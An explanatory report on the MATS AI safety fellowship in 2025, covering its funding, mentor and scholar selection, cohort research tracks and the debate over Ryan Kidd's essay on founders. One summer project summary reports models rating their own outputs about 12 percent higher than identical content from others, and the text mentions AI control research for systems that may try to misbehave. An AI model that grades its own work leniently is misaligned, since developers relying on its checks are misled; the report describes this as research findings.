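# MATS in 2025 and Ryan Kidd's case for founding AI safety organizations

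## How MATS works and who paid for it in 2025

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Alignment, part of that effort, is the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals people intend. The nonprofit MATS Research runs the program twice a year from Berkeley, California, and has a second base in London. Participants, whom MATS called scholars in 2025 and now calls fellows, spend ten weeks on a research project under a mentor, and most then continue for another six to twelve months. Co-executive director Ryan Kidd said MATS had 446 past participants in a podcast interview from around January 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Two months earlier, he had argued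 that AI safety undervalues people who found organizations.

### From a pilot of five to an independent nonprofit

Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang started MATS in 2021–22 at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and Kidd is careful to say that he was not a founder. Their pilot had no open applications. Its five participants, including Kidd, came from the first run of an online course in AI safety. They spent six weeks in a part-time reading group and then had two months for a research project.

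Ryan Kidd came to AI safety from physics. In a 2024 talk to the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese group, he said he took up AI safety during a doctorate at the University of Queensland and found afterwards that there was hardly any route into the field. Most of his management experience came from running the university's effective altruism group for several years. During the pilot he traveled to Berkeley and gave the organizers a list of recommendations, and they invited him to help run the next round. Zhang left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, Christian Smith joined, and Warlop stayed for one more program. Kidd and Smith have led MATS since. Kidd claims credit for its growth, from about 30 participants in the second program to funding for 60 soon after and, by 2024, a plan for 90 scholars twice a year. He also helped found the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety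 researchers.

MATS was not a separate legal entity until 2024. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was its fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and holds money for a project. According to Kidd, MATS outgrew this arrangement, and he and Smith set up MATS Research as a separate public charity.

### A scholar's path through the program

MATS opened applications for its Summer 2025 program on March 19 and closed most of them on April 18 (MATS, 2025). Applicants first filled in a general form and then applied to one or more streams, each the research agenda of one mentor or a small group of mentors. Every stream had its own questions, some of them hard, and each mentor judged the answers independently. MATS advised that one strong application could be worth more than several middling ones. Some streams also use a timed coding test. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of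 neural networks at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small research project and present what they find. Kidd said that in the round before his Cognitive Revolution interview, MATS accepted 4 or 5 percent of those who submitted the general form and about 7 percent of those who went on to apply to a stream.

The ten weeks ran from June 16 to August 22, at roughly 40 hours a week in a shared Berkeley office. MATS provided housing, travel and computing. A separate charity, AI Safety Support, paid each scholar a stipend of $12,000; MATS does not employ its scholars. Scholars met their mentors for at least an hour a week and wrote to them on Slack in between. Mentors differed a good deal in how much they decided the choice of project and how closely they followed the details. A research manager on the MATS staff provided support that mentors did not, through one-to-one check-ins,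 coaching and help when the work got stuck. MATS held seminars two or three times a week and had learned from earlier programs not to make them mandatory. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (May 2024), by yams, Jones, Kidd and colleagues, reported that scholars in the third program, who had to attend, valued the seminars less than later scholars who could choose.

Scholars had two milestones, a research plan and a ten-minute poster presentation to San Francisco Bay Area researchers at a closing symposium. The plan had to describe a threat from AI, how the research would reduce it, and the steps the scholar would take. When a scholar applied for the extension, reviewers read the plan double-blind and weighed it with the mentor's endorsement. The extension lasts six to twelve months, by default in London, and MATS expects scholars to work with much more autonomy by then. About 75 percent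 of participants continue to the extension.

MATS does not try to turn beginners into researchers, because ten weeks is too short. According to yams and colleagues, it is more reliable to pick applicants who are already 90 percent of the way there. Kidd said in a 2026 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety that MATS picks the people it can move fastest into leading roles, rather than those who would gain the most from the program. An alumnus's later success therefore partly reflects how MATS selects applicants. Kidd concedes that it is still hard to tell what would have happened without MATS.

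### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The May 2024 talent report is also the source of Kidd's three types of talent. MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, in the winter and spring of that year. Kidd has since described the interviewees as heads of safety teams and hiring managers, but they also included funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. The findings therefore mix what employers wanted to hire with what other people thought the field needed.

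A Connector is a strong conceptual thinker who links theory about AI risk to feasible experiments, opening new lines of research. The report's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. An Iterator is an empiricist who runs experiments quickly, learns from each and decides well what to try next. Ethan Perez of Anthropic is the report's example. An Amplifier knows enough of the science to be useful as a researcher but does best as a manager or communicator, helping others get more done. Most field-building organizations, which train, house or connect researchers but don't do the research themselves, rely on Amplifiers. The report counts MATS among these organizations, and Kidd places himself near the Amplifier type. According to the report, the types are not strict classes, and experienced researchers often fit none of them neatly.

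The type of researcher an employer wanted depended on its size. Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted Iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments. Organizations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators most, while those with between ten and thirty wanted Amplifiers most. Hardly anyone was looking for Connectors. A small lab usually exists because one Connector wanted to pursue an idea, and it has little use for a second person with a different idea. Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programs hoped to be Connectors, and the authors suspected there were too many inexperienced ones. Kidd says good Connectors typically end up leading organizations they founded.

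MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing, and Kidd himself expects them to become the most wanted type in the next year or two. Both rounds collected impressions from a few dozen people, and MATS presents the second as a synthesis, not a quantitative study.

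### The donation ledger

MATS's public *Financial Transparency* page lists the cash gifts it has received since becoming independent in 2024, by donor and date. The gifts for 2025 total $20.9 million, of which $20.0 million, or 96 percent, came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) and Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation.

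| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4,042,029 | $20,011,710 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
| Founders Pledge | $584,000 | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | $289,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $70,000 | – |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | – | $68,294 |
| Schwab Charitable | – | $50,000 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $44,000 | – |
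| Tanmay Khattar | – | $12,000 |
| Manifund | $8,365 | $10,400 |
| Total | $6,248,394 | $20,891,404 |

AI companies also gave computing credits. In November 2025, Google gave credits worth an estimated $100,000. Thinking Machines made research grants, for which MATS gives no dollar value.

The ledger's main entries for 2024 match the funders' own records. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) gives $3,382,029, the sum of two lines in the ledger. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024) gives $660,000, the same amount as the ledger's December 2024 entry. The 2025 entries match less closely. Open Philanthropy also lists two 2025 grants, totaling $2,321,550, for the research costs of the Winter 2024–25 cohort, but no two lines in the ledger add up to that amount.

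Funding for MATS grew less in 2025 than MATS Research's income, which more than tripled, because a good part of the 2024 money for the program never passed through MATS Research. AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the stipends, received $2,381,609 for MATS in May 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). It received another $709,567 that October to let up to ten mentors and scholars continue their research, according to Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant records. Including both sums brings the 2024 total to $9.3 million and lowers the increase from 3.3 times to 2.2 times. The second ratio is still rough, because AI Safety Support was still paying stipends in Summer 2025 and the 2025 column leaves out whatever it received for them that year.

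The timing of payments also distorts the comparison. Coefficient Giving's two largest payments were $11.8 million on July 23, when the Summer 2025 program was more than half over, and $3.6 million on September 12, after it had ended. Much of that money presumably pays for extensions and for 2026. The July payment looks like half of a two-year grant of about $23.6 million, though the evidence for that grant is a secondhand listing rather than Coefficient Giving's own website.

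Open Philanthropy's share of MATS's funding in 2024 was probably higher than the 65 percent in the table. It had granted BERI $2,641,368 for MATS in November 2023, and the $1.5 million that BERI passed to the newly independent charity in 2024 may well have been the remainder of that grant. If all $1.5 million came from the grant, Open Philanthropy's share was 89 percent, and MATS already depended on one funder before the large grants of 2025.

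Published figures on spending are scarce. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a profile of the charity, puts its 2024 expenses at $2.9 million and its revenue at $6.3 million, so MATS carried more than half of that year's income forward. Neither figure includes spending by AI Safety Support. The two available figures for cost per scholar come from fundraising appeals and are for one additional place, not an average. Kidd asked for $35,000 per extra scholar for Summer 2025, in late 2024, and later $40,800 for the 2026 programs. The later appeal described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving but planning to expand, with 120 fellows in each of the Summer and Winter programs, a third program in the fall, and a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. At $40,800 each, the 240 Summer and Winter places would cost $9.8 million. All the smaller donors of 2025 together gave $880,000, enough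 for about 25 extra scholars at $35,000 each.

### How MATS won its funder's trust

Open Philanthropy backed MATS almost from the beginning. It made its first grant in April 2022, then gave $1,538,000 for the third cohort, while the program still belonged to the Stanford initiative. Money for AI safety was plentiful in the summer of 2022, and much of it came from the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS took no FTX money, and he thinks the program was one of the few projects of that summer to survive.

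He gives two reasons why MATS survived. The first is that it behaved like an ordinary employer, with a human resources department and a policy for handling complaints within its community. The second, which he considers more important, is that he set out early to learn how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and then copy the method. Open Philanthropy relied on the advice of certain experts, so MATS assembled a committee of the same kind of people, including those whom Open Philanthropy did or would consult, and let their judgement shape its choice of mentors. Open Philanthropy liked the system and gave MATS more money.

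Jacob Haimes, the podcast's host, called this a red flag, or at least an orange one, because it sounded to him as if MATS chose its mentors according to what would bring in money. Kidd disagreed. He said that in the early days MATS often discussed with the funder's staff which kinds of research they wanted to support, but that it had made its selections without consulting them for at least the last two and a half years. He compared MATS to a "re-granter", someone whom a donor trusts to give money away on their own judgement. Other funders, he said, are choosier about the research they will pay for, because they look for gaps that Coefficient Giving has left.

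Kidd's answer is about interference, and nothing in the public record contradicts him on that point. But it doesn't fully address the worry, because a committee modeled on the funder's advisers will tend to share the funder's taste without any interference. Kidd also gives a reason for the committee that has nothing to do with money. He had picked the mentors for the second program largely from people whose writing he admired or who worked in the same office, and as the program grew he became alarmed at how much of the field's direction might depend on such an arbitrary choice. Asking a group of experts was the best remedy he could think of. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that the committee as a whole may be biased, so MATS reserves some places for agendas that would widen its range. Those places are a real check on the committee, but MATS decides how many there are, and it gets nearly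 all its money from one source. Critics of Kidd's case for founders raise a similar worry, that founders end up building what funders already want.

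## The Winter and Summer 2025 cohorts

The expert committee had many mentor applications to consider in 2025, because far more researchers wanted to be mentors than MATS could supply with scholars. Eighty-seven people applied to mentor in the Winter program, which ran from January 6 to March 14. Together they expected to take about 223 scholars, but MATS planned for 80. MATS later publicly described its selection process as a "chain of trust" in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose scholars, and scholars often choose their own projects. The staff oversee every step but don't claim to be experts in every branch of the field.

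### Choosing the winter mentors

MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations, and most worked in several fields. Six worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Six worked on AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to misbehave. Only one worked on agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how its goals could be aligned.

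Advisors mostly rated applicants from their own fields. For each applicant, they recorded a score from 1 to 10, the minimum and ideal number of scholars, their confidence in the rating, and any conflict of interest. The median applicant had four reviewers, and everyone had at least three except one who applied late.

As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted applicants with an average score of 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7, using places reserved for widening the range of research. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to the specialists' scores. MATS set the cut-offs partly to end up with about 80 scholars, so they did not reflect quality alone. It later made an exception for one very prominent researcher who came forward after the list was meant to be final. When some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS had offered, it gave the unused places to other mentors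 and to people on the waiting list. It ended up with 77 scholars.

MATS sorted the mentors into five tracks. The oversight and control track is about supervising AI systems and limiting the harm they can do, and the evaluations track is about testing them for dangerous abilities or tendencies. The agency track includes agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and value learning, which is how a system could learn what people want.

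| Track, Winter 2024–25 | Mentor applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 (22%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 (10%) |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 (13%) |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 (23%) |
| All (one applicant has no track) | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 |

The low rate for interpretability may reflect MATS's policy rather than weaker applicants. After its Winter 2023–24 program, MATS decided to cut back on mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal mechanisms in detail. The subject had featured in 37 percent of that cohort's talks, which MATS thought was too much. MATS wanted more work on evaluations, oversight and control, more governance mentors, and an advisory board to help with selection. It has not published advisors' scores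 by track, so outsiders can't tell how far the 29 percent rate reflects this policy or the committee's judgement.

The cut also reduced the number of interpretability mentors more than the number of scholars. The seven remaining mentors had an average of 2.6 scholars each, the most of any track, while governance mentors had 1.3. Interpretability therefore kept nearly a quarter of the cohort with fewer mentors.

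### Anonymous advisors

MATS at first published only a breakdown of its advisors by field. One reader objected that this gave outsiders almost nothing to check and asked for names, which would also make individuals accountable. MATS replied that it had promised the advisors confidentiality. It argued that advisors, like anonymous peer reviewers, would judge more honestly without fear of backlash, and that the MATS team and its main funders would safeguard the process as a journal's editors do. The reader answered that anonymous review is a recent practice in science without a strong record, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named.

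MATS later named ten advisors for the winter cohort: Michael Aird, Lawrence Chan, Adam Gleave, Lewis Hammond, Marius Hobbhahn, Alex Lawsen, Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Lee Sharkey and Buck Shlegeris. Two others asked to stay anonymous. All ten named advisors advised again for the summer cohort.

Five of the ten named advisors (Hammond, Hobbhahn, Nanda, Perez and Shlegeris) also mentored scholars in Summer 2025. MATS ignored advisors' ratings of themselves, but advisors still scored people competing with them for places. This is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to judge an agenda usually have one of their own.

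### A larger summer program

The Summer 2025 program had 98 scholars and 57 mentors. MATS accepted about half of the 115 mentor applicants, a slightly higher share than in winter, though co-mentors may have been counted differently for the two cohorts. The winter cohort had been smaller than that of Summer 2024, when MATS supported about 90 scholars with 40 mentors. MATS has become much more selective about mentors over the longer run. By Kidd's figures, its acceptance rate fell from 100 percent in Summer 2022 to 27 percent for Winter 2026.

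Five advisors joined the committee for the summer. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel works on agent foundations, and Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton work on cooperation and conflict between AI systems. Ben Garfinkel directs the Centre for the Governance of AI. Nate Thomas runs Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. MATS did not give its reasons, but three of the five added expertise in theory, where the committee had the least.

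There is no official breakdown of the 98 scholars by track. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) is the closest substitute. It lists 71 posters under six headings, and security now has its own heading. The posters name 88 scholars.

| Track, Summer 2025 | Posters | Scholars named | Share of those named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21 | 30 | 34% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 17 | 19% |
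| Interpretability | 11 | 16 | 18% |
| Agency | 9 | 9 | 10% |
| Governance and strategy | 8 | 8 | 9% |
| Security | 8 | 8 | 9% |

Interpretability's share seems to have fallen again, from 23 to 18 percent, and agency's from 13 to 10. The ten unnamed scholars could change any of these shares by several points.

Neel Nanda recruited separately, and his applications closed on February 28, before the general form opened. Candidates who pass his research task enter an online exploration phase that lasts several weeks and ends with a research sprint in pairs. He then takes the best of them into the main program. By his account, five of his eight summer scholars had hardly worked on mechanistic interpretability before. Another five people who did only his exploration phase found places with other MATS mentors.

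A mentor's interests can change quickly. In his call for applicants, *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, Nanda (2025) wrote that he had become less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activity into separate concepts. He now wanted work on models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and suggested altering that chain to see what changed. Two of his summer scholars, Uzay Macar and Paul Bogdan, developed methods for finding a chain's key sentences, which they called "thought anchors".

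### Four summer projects

MATS (2025) published a short abstract for each project, and a minority include numbers. In interpretability, Jake Ward worked with Paul Riechers on how small a change can make a language model reason well. Ward used rank-1 adapters, which keep a weight matrix W fixed and add to it the product of two vectors, b and a, so that the layer computes (W + baᵀ)x. For each input x, the adapter computes the number a·x and shifts the layer's output by that multiple of b. The adapters recovered 73 to 90 percent of reasoning performance on benchmarks. Because each adapter produces only one number per input, a researcher can look up which pieces of text make it large, and Ward found that they matched recognizable steps in reasoning. One reading is that training for reasoning mostly adjusts abilities the model already has.

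Naci Cankaya's governance project, mentored by Mauricio Baker, addressed how an inspector could verify what a data center is computing without seeing the company's secrets, a problem for any treaty on AI. Cankaya's protocol relies on confidential computing, hardware that protects data even while a chip is working on it. He estimates that one or two Nvidia DGX servers could check the output of an entire data center. The protocol is a proposal, and the estimate still needs to be tested.

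In the agency track, Daniel Zhu and his mentor Ethan Perez compared single AI agents with teams of agents at writing software. The teams' solutions were less ethical than single agents' solutions of comparable business value. Comparing solutions of similar value helps rule out the possibility that the teams were less ethical only because they got more done.

Dipika Khullar and Jack Hopkins, working with Fabien Roger, found that models rated their own outputs 12 percent higher than identical content from other sources. They found similar effects in ten leading models, for judgements of both correctness and safety. A model that checks its own work for a developer is therefore likely to be lenient.

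One MATS mentor, commenting on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), was unimpressed by the posters. The mentor wrote that a large majority of the projects looked "shallow" on a quick walk round, and that few were even heading toward a deep understanding of how intelligence works. The mentor named Tom Ringstrom as the exception, for work on planning methods that would free AI agents from always maximizing expected value, but thought Ringstrom's core assumptions were wrong. The mentor blamed incentives more than ability, saying that ten weeks is short and that a scholar's career gains most from a project outsiders can easily recognize as an achievement.

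### Whether the scholars got better

A sharper argument began in the same comments when Kidd said that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, was astonished, because he thought the median participant had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of a program, half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all", meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

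Kidd pointed to the acceptance rate for scholars, which fell from 33 percent in Summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in Summer 2025. He also said mentor ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, had consistently risen.

The acceptance rate proves little, because it falls whenever more people apply, however strong or weak they are. Habryka argued that a low rate even fits his view that a program that becomes prestigious attracts people who shape themselves to its criteria. Kidd said he had not meant the figure as proof on its own.

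Mentor ratings are better evidence, since they come from people who worked with the scholars. Habryka objected that the mentors had changed too. If newer mentors mostly want skill in machine learning, and MATS finds them people who have it, ratings will go up even if scholars are no better at what the earlier mentors valued. He asked for individual mentors' ratings over time, which would remove this problem, but Kidd had no plots ready. Kidd agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about carrying out research well, and he thought this was good. Their disagreement is therefore largely about what makes a good scholar, rather than about how MATS has changed.

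Even the rise in ratings is doubtful. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of application records and mentor evaluations, puts the average rating between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026, with no upward trend. In Winter 2023–24, mentors gave average ratings between 6.9 and 7.4 on four somewhat different questions. The rise Kidd described may have come earlier, or he may have meant another measure. Scholars may also have improved without a rise in ratings, if mentors came to expect more of them.

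Rising coding scores show that scholars have become better at coding tests, but not necessarily better researchers. According to *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a companion page to the same analysis, the accepted applicant had the higher CodeSignal score in about 77 percent of random pairings of one accepted and one rejected applicant for Summer 2025. Yet among those accepted, the score had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The test may still be useful for screening out people who can't code. The data can't rule this out, since MATS has no ratings for anyone it rejected.

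These figures don't show whether Habryka's complaint about existential risk is justified. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains that mentors rate scholars' knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. However, those ratings rise and fall with the ratings for technical skill, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression and base every rating on it.

Personal experience is the only direct evidence on that point, and it conflicts. Kidd said that from his own experience the claim about half the scholars was wrong. Simon Lermen attended both the fourth program, in 2023, and the Summer 2025 program, where he used language models to link AI researchers' profiles across websites. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, he guessed that quality had gone down slightly. He met excellent people in 2025, but the 2023 cohort had more people who greatly impressed him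 and also more who were "very incompetent". Some 2025 scholars seemed never to have thought about existential risk, although most were very concerned about it. Lermen's memory of two cohorts is weak evidence, but he has no program to defend, and his account includes evidence both for and against a decline.

A reply to Lermen suggested that both sides could be right. Early scholars, whom MATS picked more for their interest in what was then a niche subject, may have varied more in ability. The average may since have risen while the very best became rarer. If a few outstanding people account for most of a field's progress, the early cohorts could have achieved more despite a lower average. The commenter called this mostly armchair reasoning. Another commenter, under Kidd's essay, thought that people with a long-standing interest in AI safety had applied to the first programs and used up the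 supply.

Lermen proposed a closed-book test on basic questions, such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power. The test would measure what Habryka says is missing. MATS (2025) came close to requiring such knowledge when it told Summer applicants that it expected anyone accepted to have completed an introductory alignment course before starting. Lermen recalls having to take a course in 2023 but not in 2025, so MATS may not have enforced this.

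### The mentors on agent foundations

Another critic in the comments on Kidd's essay, whom Kidd calls Jeremy, said MATS had "kicked out" nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment, in favor of people working on easy and useless ones. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors. He said that both did important research and had a lot of support from PIBBSS, another research fellowship, and that one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar. Kidd called it a tough decision, based on the committee's advice and feedback from past scholars, and said he had offered both mentors help with hiring.

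Jeremy confirmed he meant those two and admitted he knew no details. He also called MATS the most impressively well-run organization he had come across. His accusation as first worded therefore doesn't hold up, but Kidd's answer covers only the people MATS turned away, not whether theorists were becoming rarer among the mentors.

The winter acceptance rates show no bias against theory, since agency applicants were accepted at nearly the average rate. But agency is a broad label: of the nine agency posters in the summer, about four describe work on language models, and the other five are closer to theory. A commenter replying to Lermen counted mentors by what they study. Of the five agency mentors in the newest list, only two were trying to work out what agency is, compared with six in an early, smaller program. The count relies on the commenter's own sorting and on a guess about which early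 program it was, but unlike the acceptance rates, it measures what Jeremy was complaining about.

Jeremy's remaining disagreement was about responsibility. He thought Kidd should do better than the field as a whole at deciding which research matters, and that deferring to a committee did not excuse him from this. In the winter round, that committee had one specialist in agent foundations, so an applicant in that field with the usual three or more reviewers got most of their scores from people who worked in other areas.

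## Kidd's case for founders and the objections to it

Jeremy's complaint about the mentors came up in a larger argument about who should lead the field's growth. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that AI safety gives people who start organizations or do other field-building too little status compared with researchers and prolific writers. He thinks this drives likely founders and Amplifiers out of the field and slows its growth. He doesn't tell anyone in the essay to avoid AI companies, and he said in the comments that he would like more people doing safety work at Anthropic. He also said he was not mainly addressing junior people.

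Kidd called the essay "hot takes" with less support than he would like, declared a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and listed ChatGPT as a co-author. The conflict matters because he runs a training program and names such programs, alongside founders, as the main constraint on the field.

### The argument

Kidd's first premise is that an ordinary hire adds one person's work, while the founder of a research group or training program recruits, trains and places many others.

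He also thinks the people most worried about AI are rarely the type to start organizations. They tend to be skeptical, cautious and drawn to theory, while founders seek out investors and release unfinished products to see what happens. A field that recruits people through their worry about catastrophe will therefore have too few founders unless it looks for them specifically.

People also have incentives to choose research over founding, because research roles often bring more prestige, higher salaries and better access to offices and advisors. Many successful founders in AI safety, such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, do a lot of research themselves, which Kidd takes as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige more than building organizations. Several of his critics argued that safety organizations do better with a researcher in charge, which could equally explain the pattern.

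Finally, Kidd thinks founders could steer existing public interest and private money. He points to opinion polls, a wave of venture-backed AI security startups, and the unlikely coalition, including Steve Bannon and child-safety groups, that defeated a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the United States. If safety-minded founders don't use this interest and money, he expects worse projects to do so.

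Kidd traces the imbalance to effective altruism and rationalism, the movements that popularized AI safety. Their founders were largely academics and technical specialists, and rationalists admire "wizard power", such as making an original discovery, more than "king power", such as raising an army of researchers. He says the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours made this worse by interviewing mostly researchers on its podcast and publishing only a thin guide to becoming a founder. Grantmakers sometimes deliberately held back young organizations. On Into AI Safety, Jacob Haimes suggested that podcasts favor researchers for a more mundane reason, which is that a researcher's latest paper gives an episode a ready-made theme.

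To address this, Kidd says podcasts should interview more founders, and career advisers should treat founding and field-building as careers in their own right. He wants funders to invite proposals for new organizations and give examples of what they want to see. He also says shared offices should hold events for aspiring founders, and training programs should introduce them to advisors, investors and fiscal sponsors. He advises would-be founders to apply to an incubator, circulate a one-page pitch, and approach investors once they can see a way to earn revenue.

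Kidd answers the objection that great founders succeed without help by saying that support is unlikely to hurt and may reach people who lack connections. He says that he, for example, would have struggled to meet the people who helped MATS grow if not for a workshop in the winter of 2021–22. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization of his most persistent critic, Oliver Habryka, ran that workshop.

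The evidence on status is mostly personal testimony. A field-builder in the comments knew several capable builders who had given up on AI safety, and thought people applied a double standard by expecting builders to ignore prestige while being happy for researchers to follow it. A leader of Redwood Research said that social pressure in the field probably made their own decisions worse, and that low prestige made hiring harder for MATS. Neel Nanda, by contrast, thought founding was already fairly high status, at least once an organization seemed to be making progress.

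Kidd's own hiring figures complicate the claim that low status keeps people away. He told Into AI Safety that some of his operations staff had watched faces fall when they described their jobs at AI safety offices. But MATS had recently hired only 2 or 3 percent of applicants for operations roles, and he conceded that the stigma did not seem to have reduced the number of qualified applicants. This shows that a low-status job can still attract plenty of people, but it doesn't refute the essay, because operations staff are not founders.

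### The growth figures

According to the essay, the number of people applying to mentor at MATS grows by a factor of 2.2 a year and the number applying as scholars by 1.8, while the number working in safety research grows by only 1.25. Kidd discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Growing tenfold in that time requires a yearly factor of about 1.33, and growing a hundredfold requires about 1.78. At Kidd's figure of 1.25, the field would be about six times larger after eight years.

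The low end of his target is therefore not far from the current trend. Annual growth would have to rise from 25 to 33 percent, and at the current rate the field would still grow tenfold in a little over ten years. To reach the high end, annual growth would have to triple. The essay treats tenfold and hundredfold growth as one goal and doesn't explain why the field needs to be anywhere near 100 times larger.

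Kidd gave lower figures on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, saying that scholar applications grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, depending on how one counts, and mentor applications by a factor of about 1.5. He credited the 25 percent figure for the field to an analysis by Stephen McAleese on LessWrong. On these numbers, applications still grow faster than jobs, but by a smaller margin than in the essay.

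The gap also does not show that founders are what is missing. Kidd guessed in January that many employers have a very high bar, with "maybe a deficit of founders as well", which is more tentative than the essay. He said hiring managers have money and vacancies but struggle to find people good enough to justify the extra work of managing them. New organizations would compete for the same people. They would relieve the shortage only if they could make good use of people existing employers turn down. That takes good managers, so this evidence supports the case for Amplifiers at least as strongly as the case for founders.

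More training alone could widen the gap. In *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a podcast episode from BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory AI safety courses, Kidd discussed plans for MATS to grow another tenfold. Unless employers grow too, a program of that size would produce many more people looking for the same jobs.

### Whether growth needs new organizations

Habryka agreed that many more people should start organizations but found Kidd's arguments weak. He said that anyone who just wants to enlarge the field can join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another big employer, which can absorb a great deal of talent. He meant that enlarging the field is not enough reason to found an organization. He was not recommending that people join these employers, since he thinks the results would often be bad.

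Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field's growth by starting a research group or training program than by joining one of these employers. He gave no argument for this, but another commenter argued that an employee contributes the difference between their work and the next-best candidate's, while an organization might not exist without its founder. This argument works for an unusual organization, but less well for one that somebody else would soon have started.

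An earlier essay, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argued the opposite of Habryka, saying that a lot of talent was going unused because existing organizations could not grow fast enough to hire it. Its author had just founded an AI safety organization, and so shared Kidd's conflict of interest. Kidd's January figures partly support Habryka. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while the nonprofit FAR.AI and MATS itself were doubling. If the whole field grows by only a quarter, these groups must be a small part of it or be hiring people who already work in it.

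Habryka's deeper worry was that fast growth makes selection harder. In the essay, Kidd admits he doesn't really understand the fear of diluting the field, because grantmakers and selective programs can keep their standards high. Habryka answered that people who feel entitled to the field's money and jobs will work against those standards. In his view, they learn what evaluators look for and imitate it, which makes every signal of quality less reliable, and in the worst case organized groups try to make the field's judgement worse. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to admit more students and inflate grades.

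Kidd said he might be naive, but he had not felt much pressure from rejected applicants for MATS to lower its standards. He thought AI safety was far from having the universities' problem, which in any case had not destroyed them. This answers only part of the objection, because successful applicants who have learned to look right are harder to notice than rejected applicants who complain. The dispute over scholar quality at MATS was largely about whether the program's measures would identify such applicants.

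Other commenters raised problems that Kidd had left out. Screening takes experts' time, and stricter screening rejects more good candidates. Newcomers learn from their peers, so weak local groups hold people back before they reach a selective program. If a community grows too fast, newcomers arrive before the previous ones have learned enough to teach them. The field-builder who supported Kidd pointed out that banks and trading firms cope with applicants who game their criteria, but admitted that it is harder in AI safety to tell good work from work that only looks good.

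Growth also requires enough useful work for people to do. Kidd told Into AI Safety that people running labs say they have more ideas than they can carry out. He asked how those who dismiss all current ideas and want radically new ones would recognize a good one. He said their reasons for ruling out today's research would rule out anything. That is a fair reply to people who dismiss everything, but his evidence that there are enough ideas comes from people whose own ideas have already won funding.

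### How much experience a founder needs

Nanda wanted more good founders but generally recommended founding only to people with experience in the field. He argued that an entry-level researcher can defer to a mentor, while a founder has nobody to defer to and must constantly judge what is worth doing, often without a clear sign when those judgments are wrong. He expected most attempts to start mechanistic interpretability organizations to fail. He thought field-building was somewhat less risky but also required strong connections and a sense of what works. He could hardly think of a successful safety organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder, and he worried about promoting founding loudly to junior people.

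A commenter asked whether Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, had begun with such a person. Kidd named its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, who joined shortly after it started. Another commenter objected that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety, and found none on Akin's LinkedIn profile. Apollo may be a counterexample to Nanda's claim, but one comment about a profile is weak evidence. Kidd did not present Apollo as a counterexample.

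Kidd's main reply was that people learn founding, like research, by doing it. He used Nanda himself as an example. When Kidd first asked him to mentor at MATS, Nanda had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd knew, little mentoring experience, but he became one of the field's most influential mentors. The example is a good argument for backing promising people early, but Nanda was already a researcher, and a mentor inside an existing program has support that a founder lacks.

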